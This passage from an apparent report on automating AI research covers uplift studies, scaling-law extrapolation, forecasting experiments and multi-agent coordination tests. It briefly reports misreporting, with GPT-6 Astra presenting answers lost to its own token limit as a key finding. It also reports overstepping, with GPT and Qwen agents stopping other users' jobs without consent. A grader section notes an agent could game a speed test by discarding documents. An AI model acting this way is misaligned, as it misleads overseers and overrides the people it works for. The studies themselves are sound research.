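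METR thinks the real speedup in early 2026 was probably larger than in its data, but cannot say by how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, and no equally careful estimate has replaced it. Models have improved a lot since it was measured, and many developers now give whole tasks to agents rather than accept or reject suggestions one at a time.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely on people's own impressions. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the developers in the trial without their noticing. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

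METR has since run an experiment in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot does not show how either model compares with working without AI. The task also resembles one in RE-Bench, so it contains none of the difficulties of a large codebase.

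### What a 90% share of code means

Figures from inside AI companies seem very different. Anthropic reported in its October filing to go public that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September (Ducellier, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Claude's share of merged code was over 80% in May, up from single digits when the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, according to a Brazilian news report (iMasters, *Anthropic admite*, 2026).

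The large share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes is strong evidence that agents can be useful in a large private codebase. Engineers would be unlikely to merge so much of it if it regularly broke code elsewhere that depended on it or ignored the company's conventions. The share is also far too high to come only from small scripts and simple fixes.

Anthropic's figure of 90% for the share of code Claude writes is weak evidence of what Claude can do unaided. Suppose an engineer spends a morning deciding how a new feature should work, rejects Claude's first two versions, explains what is wrong with the third, and merges it after Claude corrects it. Anthropic's figure counts all of the merged code as Claude's. FrontierCode would score Claude's first version, and OpenAI's strict measure would count the task as a failure because it allows no human intervention. The 90% figure is therefore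 compatible with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August.

Claude's share also depends on the total amount of code. According to Infobae's report on the filing, daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were over 45 times the 2024 level. If an engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 still wrote 100 by hand, and Claude added another 4,400, Claude's share would be 98%. The share could therefore exceed 90% even if Claude had taken over none of the work that people did before. Claude has surely taken over much of that work, but the percentage alone does not show how much.

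METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, despite a 45-fold increase in code. Some of the extra code is probably worth little, and people still have to review the important parts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found this review bottleneck in data from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made developers more productive at writing code, but the companies' software output rose by less. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

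## Whether small experiments show which ideas to scale

Agents that write code faster also let a company try more ideas. A research team may have hundreds of possible changes to its architecture, training data or optimizer, and it can test each one on a small model with little compute. But it has enough compute for only a few large runs, so it must choose which changes to include. If small experiments reliably identify the right ones, an agent that does well on benchmark research tasks could do much of the choosing too. Otherwise, choosing well requires large experiments or a kind of judgement that small tasks don't test.

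Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers had long lists of ideas and that the hard part was narrowing them down with imperfect information. They test an idea at several model sizes and check whether the improvement follows a trend, but "you never actually know if the trend will hold", and some things that help small models hurt large ones. Every pretraining team therefore has to divide its compute between research and scaling up the best recipe it already has. Large runs provide information that a team can't get any other way, and a team that only refined small models could end up favouring methods that don't scale.

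### From a small trial to a large run

The usual method starts with a ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained with the same recipe. The smallest models take very little compute to train. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion weights then takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or about 65,000 with four million.

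The team then fits a scaling law to the results. A common form is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is a floor that the loss cannot go below. The other constants come from the fit. If the team always divides its compute $C$ between $N$ and $D$ in the best way, the excess loss is a power of compute:

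$$L - E \propto C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which the team can extend to the size of the large run. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It also warns that small runs alone can't establish that a trend will hold.

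Next, the team has to choose settings for the larger model, especially the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The best rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one, and trying 20 rates at full scale would take too much compute. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, is a set of rules for adjusting such settings as a model gets wider. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs, and during an update the terms tend to move in the same direction. At the same learning rate, the outputs of a layer with 16 times as many inputs would change about 16 times as much. For Adam, a common optimizer, muP divides the rate by 16 to compensate. If 0.008 was best at a width of 512, the rule gives 0.0005 at a width of 8,192.

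Other optimizers need different rules, which Qiu, Chen and colleagues derive in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). With Muon, for example, the learning rate depends only on a layer's proportions, so it stays the same if both dimensions of the layer grow by the same factor.

The team also has to combine changes that it tested separately, and the combined gain is rarely as large as the product of the separate gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute several well-known improvements save compared with an LSTM, an older kind of language model. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but together the changes reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. This may happen, for instance, because two changes fix the same weakness.

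Finally, the team might test the combined recipe in a run one-hundredth the size of the large one, which would cost about $1.4 million at the prices used earlier. Someone would then decide whether to commit to the recipe.

### An example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose that two recipes have these excess losses, with compute $C$ measured in units of the small run:

$$\text{A: } C^{-0.050} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 1.05 \times C^{-0.058}$$

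If the small run is a full RE-Bench attempt, a large run of 10²⁶ operations is about a million units.

| Compute | Excess loss of A | Excess loss of B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 5.0% worse |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.919 | 3.1% worse |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.804 | 1.2% worse |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.6% better |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.615 | 2.5% better |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.471 | 6.0% better |

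The curves cross where $1.05 = C^{0.008}$, which gives

$$C = 1.05^{1/0.008} \approx 450$$

These small percentages correspond to large differences in compute. In the small run, B would need 2.3 times as much compute to match A. At a million units, A would need 3.4 times as much to match B, so a company that chose A would spend about $480 million instead of $140 million to reach the same loss.

An agent scored on the small run would do better by choosing A. A team that tested both at 1, 10 and 100 units would find A ahead each time, but it would also see the gap shrink by about two percentage points at each step and could work out that B might overtake A. The team would need precise measurements, because if each excess loss had a random error of 1%, extending the trend from these three sizes to the large run would still put A ahead about one time in nine. A run at 10,000 units would probably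 show B ahead. It would use only 1% of the large run's compute, but as much as 10,000 small runs.

### Choosing training data

The most extensive public test of such decisions is about which text to train on. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from four million to a billion weights, and three random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether results from small models correctly predicted which recipe would do better at a billion weights on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

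Ranking the recipes by their results at 150 million weights put about 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes did no better for the same compute, although a fitted law, unlike a ranking at one size, can in principle predict that one recipe will overtake another. Magnusson and colleagues often saw trends cross, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. For some recipes, the largest models' scores had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points between seeds.

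An accuracy of 80% from such a simple method is encouraging for small experiments, but the test covered a narrow range of scale. The 150-million-weight models used about 2% of the compute of the largest models, which themselves used only about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or about as much compute as seven RE-Bench attempts.

Scoring small models by the probability they give to the correct answer, rather than by how often they answer correctly, can make small experiments useful on more benchmarks. Tiny models get few hard questions right, but these probabilities may already differ between recipes. With this measure, 0.01% of the target compute was enough to predict more than 80% of the comparisons between recipes on several benchmarks, including two coding tests. It didn't help with two mathematics benchmarks.

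Rankings can also reverse with a much smaller increase in scale than in the invented example. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited set of text. For a model with 35 million weights, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but at 80 million weights, 24 was clearly better.

Even at a single model size, the learning rate can change which dataset does better. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a well-known dataset with a version with more duplicates removed. For a 125-million-parameter model, the original was better at one common learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. Each dataset has its own best learning rate, so testing them all at the same rate favours some over others.

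Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a learning rate far too low for normal use. The updates are then so small that the result depends almost entirely on whether the data push the weights in a useful direction. When they tested this on 23 recipes, the rank correlation between the small model and carefully tuned billion-weight models rose above 0.95, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

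### Optimizers that lose their lead

Many inventors of new optimizers have reported that their method trains a model twice as fast as AdamW, the long-standing default. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including Muon, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They defined the speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the alternative needed. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time until no change helped.

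Much of the advantage reported for alternatives to AdamW came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only AdamW's learning rate made one widely used recipe up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the lead of the best ones, including Muon, shrank with scale until they were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion weights. Rankings could also change during a run as the learning rate fell towards the end, so a team that stopped its trials early might choose the wrong optimizer.

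Qiu and colleagues disagree about the cause. When they scaled the settings with muP and reduced weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) in proportion to width, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong scaling, the advantage quickly vanished. They also point out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so a slight error in tuning can create or hide a speed-up of this size.

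A good idea can therefore fail in a larger model because engineers chose the wrong settings for it. Neither study included a model with more than 1.4 billion weights. Muon's later use in training Kimi K2 shows that it works for a far larger model, but not how much compute it saves there.

Poor tuning matters most in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that as models grew from 4 million to 134 million weights, the share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% to 28.1%. When they fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights, they found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, but 256 such runs could take up to four times the compute of a full RE-Bench attempt. An agent limited to the compute of one attempt could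 easily reject a good idea because of poor tuning.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues then applied the method to the question of where a transformer should normalise its intermediate values, which means rescaling them to keep them in a steady range. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on normalising before each sublayer ("pre-norm") instead of after it ("post-norm"). Pre-norm also did better in small models with up to 134 million weights, but the extrapolation was ambiguous. Pre-norm would stay ahead if both designs had the same floor $E$, but post-norm would eventually overtake it if each had its own. They chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better over the range they had measured. They had to judge which evidence to trust, and this was easier because the right answer was already known.

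### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the most important improvements may be the hardest to recognise in small models. They trained transformers and LSTMs with at most 29 million weights. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute used to train notable 2023 models gives a factor of about 350.

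Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much compute a correction to the scaling laws saved. Early experiments had suggested increasing the number of weights much faster than the amount of text, so developers trained several large models on too little text. Later work found that the two should grow at the same rate, and traced much of the error to choices that distort results in small models. By 2023, this correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the correction and the switch to transformers together made up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for.

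Most other improvements behaved differently. Removing four standard refinements made to the transformer after 2017 hardly changed the slope of its curve, so small experiments would have shown roughly how much they were worth. This fits both Muon's success and the worry about small tasks, because an agent working on one node could find many ordinary improvements yet overlook a new architecture whose advantage was still small at that scale.

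The factor of 350 is uncertain because it depends on a long extrapolation, and LSTMs might have done better with more tuning, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analyses data from past models, found that changes in the slopes had contributed little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past gains were greater at large scales, and concludes that even much better algorithms might bring limited benefits until companies had the compute to use them.

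### From lower loss to better abilities

Even a correct prediction of the loss may not show which model will be more useful. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them. On others it jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed better.

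These problems are most serious when the training data change. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) identifies the pretraining data as the main factor in how loss relates to results on other tasks. When the data stay the same, models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities, which is why Lourie, Cho and colleagues recommend their method only for changes to the model. An agent looking for a better optimizer can therefore judge candidates by loss. An agent looking for better data also needs to test the model's abilities, and a small model may be too weak to show any difference on those tests.

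### Forecasting the results of experiments

Deciding what to scale partly requires forecasting, and several studies have tested whether language models can predict an experiment's result before it is run. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked models which idea had performed better. Off-the-shelf models of the time, such as o3, did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for finding older papers, picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

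On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 29 right and the majority vote of five experts got 22. People evidently find the task hard too, at least when they spend only about nine minutes on each pair. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models with 11,488 pairs.

Newer models can make useful forecasts without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for eight machine learning competitions, had agents carry them out, and asked five models to predict each change in score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the ideas. Its forecasts had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the real results, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Under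 a simple statistical model, the idea it ranked first would achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain, because the correlation between forecasts and results is $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.7$.

All five models underestimated large effects, which could be a serious weakness when searching for the rare idea that matters most. The task may also have been easier than choosing between ideas in practice, because half of the ideas came from prompts asking for a change that would lower the score. A research team normally chooses among ideas that somebody expects to help.

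Records of earlier experiments improve forecasts considerably. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, which took about 172,000 H100-hours. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict results it hadn't seen. In five settings, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the real results was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Records from other settings helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five pretraining settings. When the model could choose three of 16 experiments, records from other settings roughly halved the gain it missed by not choosing the best one.

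A change that helped in past experiments may not help in a new setting. In one case, variants of Muon had usually helped in other settings, so a statistical method that averaged similar experiments predicted that one would also help in a setting called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made its result worse by 0.036. Even without any records of past experiments, Claude had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

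In another comparison, the weakest of 13 models given records made better rankings than the strongest model without them. A public test without a company's records could therefore greatly underestimate how well an agent would choose experiments inside that company.

None of these studies tests whether a model can use small runs to predict the results of large ones. In the Amazon-led study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, for instance, all the pretraining models had 100 to 190 million weights. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) comes closer by training agents to learn from experiments that use little compute and then choose settings for ones that use much more. The training uses recorded results that took more than a million GPU-hours to produce. But choosing settings for a known method is a narrower task than deciding which new method to scale up.

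### A test with withheld large runs

A direct test would give an agent the small-run results for perhaps 20 recipes and enough compute for a few more trials. The agent would choose one recipe to scale, and the evaluator would compare the choice with large runs that the agent had never seen. The best metric would be the extra compute needed to make up for a wrong choice. In the invented example, choosing A would require 3.4 times as much compute, whereas confusing two nearly equal recipes would require almost no extra. The evaluator could compare the agent with a simple ranking at one size, a fitted scaling law and experienced researchers.

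RE-Bench already includes a single-node task of this form, in which an agent chooses training settings based on smaller runs. The DataDecide models could support a somewhat larger version, in which the agent would try to beat the 80% accuracy of simple ranking. However, the DataDecide results are public, so an agent may know them from its training data.

AI companies have better material, but their records are incomplete because they mostly scale the ideas that looked good in small trials and seldom learn how the rejected ones would have performed at scale. If an agent preferred a rejected idea, nobody could tell whether the agent was right.

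Large runs are also too rare to measure skill precisely. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten decisions right, so a good record over ten decisions could easily be luck. Forty runs at a hundredth of the full size would measure skill more precisely and could include ideas the company had rejected, but they would cost about $56 million.

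## Coordination and knowledge held inside the organisation

A company that has picked a good idea still has to get it into the model. Other teams are changing the same code, competing for the same chips and preparing their own changes for the same large run. An agent working on a benchmark research task faces none of these problems because it has a complete written brief, a machine to itself and a goal nobody else is pursuing.

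### One change on its way into a large run

Suppose that a researcher wants to change the router in a mixture-of-experts model so that it spreads tokens more evenly among the experts. The idea is sound, and the code takes an afternoon to write. The researcher still depends on other people at every stage:

| Stage | What the researcher needs from others | In a benchmark research task |
|---|---|---|
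| Checking earlier work | A team dropped a similar router last year. Two colleagues remember why, but the researcher doesn't know whom to ask | The brief contains everything the agent needs |
| Getting chips | A trial a hundredth the size of the large run costs about $1.4 million, and other teams want the same chips | The budget is fixed and there are no rivals |
| Changing shared code | Another team maintains the router and plans to rewrite it next month | The agent has its own copy of the code |
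| Joining the large run | Other teams have changes too, and somebody has to test them together | There is only one change |
| Handing over | The engineers on the night shift must know which odd measurements are normal with the new router | The task ends with a score |
| Serving the model | The inference team has to support the new router before release | There are no users |

Combining changes quickly gets harder as their number grows, because any two may interfere and $n$ changes form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Five changes form 10 pairs, but 20 form 190, which is far too many to test at scale, so teams have to warn each other about likely clashes. For instance, a new router alters the traffic between chips, which matters to anyone rewriting the communication code.

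Competition for chips is intense because any chip that becomes free is soon put to another use. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers who want chips therefore have to persuade somebody that their experiment is a more valuable use of them than the alternatives, and some fail. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused or cut funding requests from researchers working on projects other than language models.

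### What agents can learn from records

On one view, much of the knowledge that this work requires is tacit: people pick it up on the job and rarely write it down. After a few months, an employee knows which team's estimates are optimistic and which measurements nobody trusts. A mature codebase also has unwritten conventions. An agent can't look these things up, so it would have to learn them from experience, which models have been weak at. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models which repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, showed little sign of learning from their earlier attempts. However, playing a board game is very different from working in an organisation, and stronger models have come out since.

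The opposing view is that a frontier company records a great deal in messages, logs and code, and that agents can absorb it much faster than a new employee can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents can "instantly grasp large bodies of information" and that a company can copy them at will. If a copy keeps the original's working context, a handover that takes a departing engineer a week could be almost immediate. In the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, past records made Claude much better at forecasting experiments, which shows that they contain useful knowledge.

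In the router example, an agent with access to old messages might find last year's discussion in seconds, while a new employee would not know it existed. But if the two colleagues had settled the matter over lunch, the agent would find nothing, and the employee might still hear about it by asking around.

OpenAI's September 2026 post on research acceleration contains some evidence for the second view. Researchers were posting less often in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments also saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Fortune reported that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI's post mentions only one. Agents can apparently now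 provide some of the help that used to come from specialists.

But technical support is probably the easiest kind of organisational knowledge for an agent to acquire. The error message, the code and the logs often contain the answer, and the researcher soon finds out whether a fix works. Support questions don't cover other kinds of organisational knowledge, such as how to persuade a sceptical director. The count also includes only new threads in one channel, so it doesn't measure whether the agents' answers were as good as a specialist's. Better documentation or more reliable systems could also have reduced the number of questions.

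OpenAI describes its evidence of the agents' skill at troubleshooting as anecdotal, and it has a commercial interest in the finding. It makes a similar claim in *The work now within reach*, an article aimed at business customers. Toner and colleagues warn that evidence on automating AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases like this one. People had to step in on many longer tasks. They may sometimes have been supplying context that the agent could not find, but OpenAI's figures don't separate this from correcting bad work.

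### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own staff

Epoch AI tested agents on this kind of context-gathering by giving them its own staff's work. In the Epoch Automation Reports, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research on AI data centres and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

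In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would be willing to automate a task only if a model met every requirement, and it would have rejected or sent back all of these results if an employee had submitted them. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so the 65% doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to automation.

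Some failures involved knowledge that organisations tend not to write down. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. Others came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output tokens so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A colleague who had run similar experiments would probably have spotted the mistake at once.

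Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard on the remaining tasks.

Like a frontier company, Epoch AI has staff who do open-ended research with their own habits and standards, but it is far smaller and has no large training runs. The test also covers only what an agent can learn from documents. A new employee could ask a colleague what a good chart looks like and revise the first draft, so an agent with the same opportunity might score well above 65%.

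### Sixteen researchers and one budget

Other experiments test several agents at once. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closest to testing negotiation for chips. Between four and 16 simulated researchers each have an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight. The agents share one token budget, which is too small to run every job in full. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The agents can start, shrink or stop jobs and message each other. Each agent has its own user's description of deadlines and consequences, which indicates how important that user's jobs are.

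Paliskara and colleagues compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's requests. The scores are shares of the greatest value that the budget allows:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Messages helped, but the teams still achieved less than half as much as the coordinator. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often interfered too much instead, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per night. Those nights usually produced more total value, but the researchers whose jobs were stopped would have reason to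 object.

The best remedy was to add a leader, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. Paliskara and colleagues found that this improved the Claude teams at every size. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams with four and eight users did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

In a second experiment, four users each want a fix merged before a release, but their agents share one or two testing machines and can't finish everything. Teams merged about 80% of the achievable value, compared with just over 90% for the coordinator, mainly because they rarely put the most valuable fixes first. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well as those with a leader, at around 97%. The teams evidently lacked a shared list of priorities rather than skill at merging, though this comes from three scenarios with few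 repetitions.

The shared budget is a fair model of a cluster that many researchers use, but the simulation lasts only one night and the users never step in. Real researchers can complain to a manager, and they remember who took their chips last week. A frontier company would also set priorities in advance, which helped most in the simulation.

Another weakness of agents that run on the same model is that they tend to react in the same way to the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services and could complete eight jobs only if they split up. When all of them learned that one service had started working again, they could all choose it and leave the other idle. If each had chosen the recovered service with 81% probability, the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.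 In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a job queue sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

### Work that belongs to nobody

Agents can also fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can meet both requirements. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so the budget allows treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 have sepsis. The agents have to choose between safety and cost.

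One experiment compared a single agent with a team of nine, all running on the same model, at writing a program to detect sepsis. The team's manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about five for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

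Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. Coders were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and those who noticed that it missed patients often treated this as someone else's responsibility. On average across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. This gap fell to four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task.

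Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to have one coder act as safety lead, who could change any file to make the finished program safe.

The same thing could happen to the router if its inventor tests it with the old data, the data team tests its new data with the old router, and nobody tests the new router with the new data. A frontier company has many more boundaries between teams than this experiment, but it also has staff whose job, much like the safety lead's, is to make the whole run work. The experiment was small enough for one agent to do everything, used only Claude models, and measured which goal the agents favoured, not whether they could build a good program.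 It is therefore better evidence about how teams of agents overlook problems than about how well they would do AI research.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Knowledge can also get lost when one agent has it and the others don't. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the right choice depended on facts that only individual agents had. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. Similarly, a colleague who knows why last year's router failed has to mention the reason, and the others have to give it enough weight.

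Even a clear message can be seen too late. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, agents arranged group meals and trips for which one user had a special request. The agent placing the order was sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Some coordination failures evidently have simple technical fixes. With Opus 5, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of the failed attempts succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

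Newer models also coordinate better in some ways. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game together, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes that were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged changes often and genuinely shared code. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. A leader may help more with ranking known tasks than when nobody knows what a good result looks like.

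Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will increasingly train agents to cooperate instead of relying on prompts. If so, many of these failures may be temporary. But Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between teams and single agents shrinks in more capable models, so better single-agent scores alone would not show that the problem is going away.

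A company could also avoid some coordination by giving one agent work that used to need several people. The single agent did better than the team in both main studies. Relying on single agents would also make benchmark results more informative, since benchmarks measure agents working alone. This approach has limits, however. Even when it could see every request, the Opus 5 coordinator achieved only 64% of the possible value for at most 16 users, and far more people compete for chips at a frontier company.

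## Tests built from real laboratory work

Every frontier company has a large archive of problems its staff have already solved, along with the code, measurements and messages from the time. An authentic work item is a test task taken from such work, for example a merged code change or a past failure. SWE-bench and InfraDev use items from public projects. A company can also make items from its private software and failed experiments, but preparing an item as a test can remove much of what made it hard.

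### From a two-day slowdown to a test

Suppose a training job on 512 chips slows from 8.0 to 9.6 seconds per step one Tuesday, without an error message. Technicians replaced a network switch that morning, so the engineers spend the first day investigating the network. On Wednesday they time each worker separately and find that a few are late at every step, but not always the same few.

The cause is a colleague's change to the code that packs documents into batches. The old code spread long documents evenly among the workers. Now one worker may get a single document of 8,192 tokens while another gets eight documents of 1,024. Attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with each other, takes an amount of work proportional to the square of a document's length. The worker with the long document therefore has eight times as much of this work, and the others have to wait for it:

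$$\frac{8{,}192^2}{8 \times 1{,}024^2} = 8$$

An evaluator could turn this incident into a test in five steps.

1. Choose the item. The engineers are sure of the cause, because undoing the change restored the speed, and the code and measurements still exist. If they had simply restarted the job and the problem had gone away, there would be no known answer to grade against.
2. Restore the earlier state. The evaluator returns the code to Tuesday afternoon, with the faulty change included, and removes the fix and every later message that names the cause.
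3. Write the brief. It might read: "Training steps have taken 9.6 seconds since Tuesday instead of 8.0. Find the cause and fix it." Mentioning uneven batches would give the answer away, and so would supplying only the packing code. The message about the network switch should stay, because it misled the engineers too.
4. Build the grader. A marking scheme can check whether the agent names the packing change and explains why the workers wait. To test the fix, a program can train for 200 steps on new documents and measure the speed. It must also check that no text is missing, because an agent could restore the speed by throwing away the long documents.
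5. Check the test. The engineers' fix must pass, and both the faulty code and the version that discards documents must fail. Engineers who know nothing about the incident should then try the task.

The second step is the hardest, because the evaluator can't easily restore a cluster of 512 chips. The evaluator could give the agent only the recorded measurements. If these include Wednesday's timings, the agent skips the most difficult part of the diagnosis, but without them the problem may be impossible to solve. The evaluator could also reproduce the slowdown on one node, where eight workers with uneven batches would also wait for each other. This works for the slowdown, but it wouldn't for a fault that appears only on hundreds of chips.

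The last step also shows how long the task takes. If the new engineers need three hours, it is a three-hour test, even though the incident took two days. The original engineers had to find the right logs and wait for chips, and the evaluator has already done both for people taking the test.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan made similar checks when they built the tasks in *ResearchGym* (2026) from published papers. They removed each paper's new method from its code, then put it back to confirm that the setup could reproduce the reported scores. They also checked by hand that the starting code ran and contained no hints of the method.

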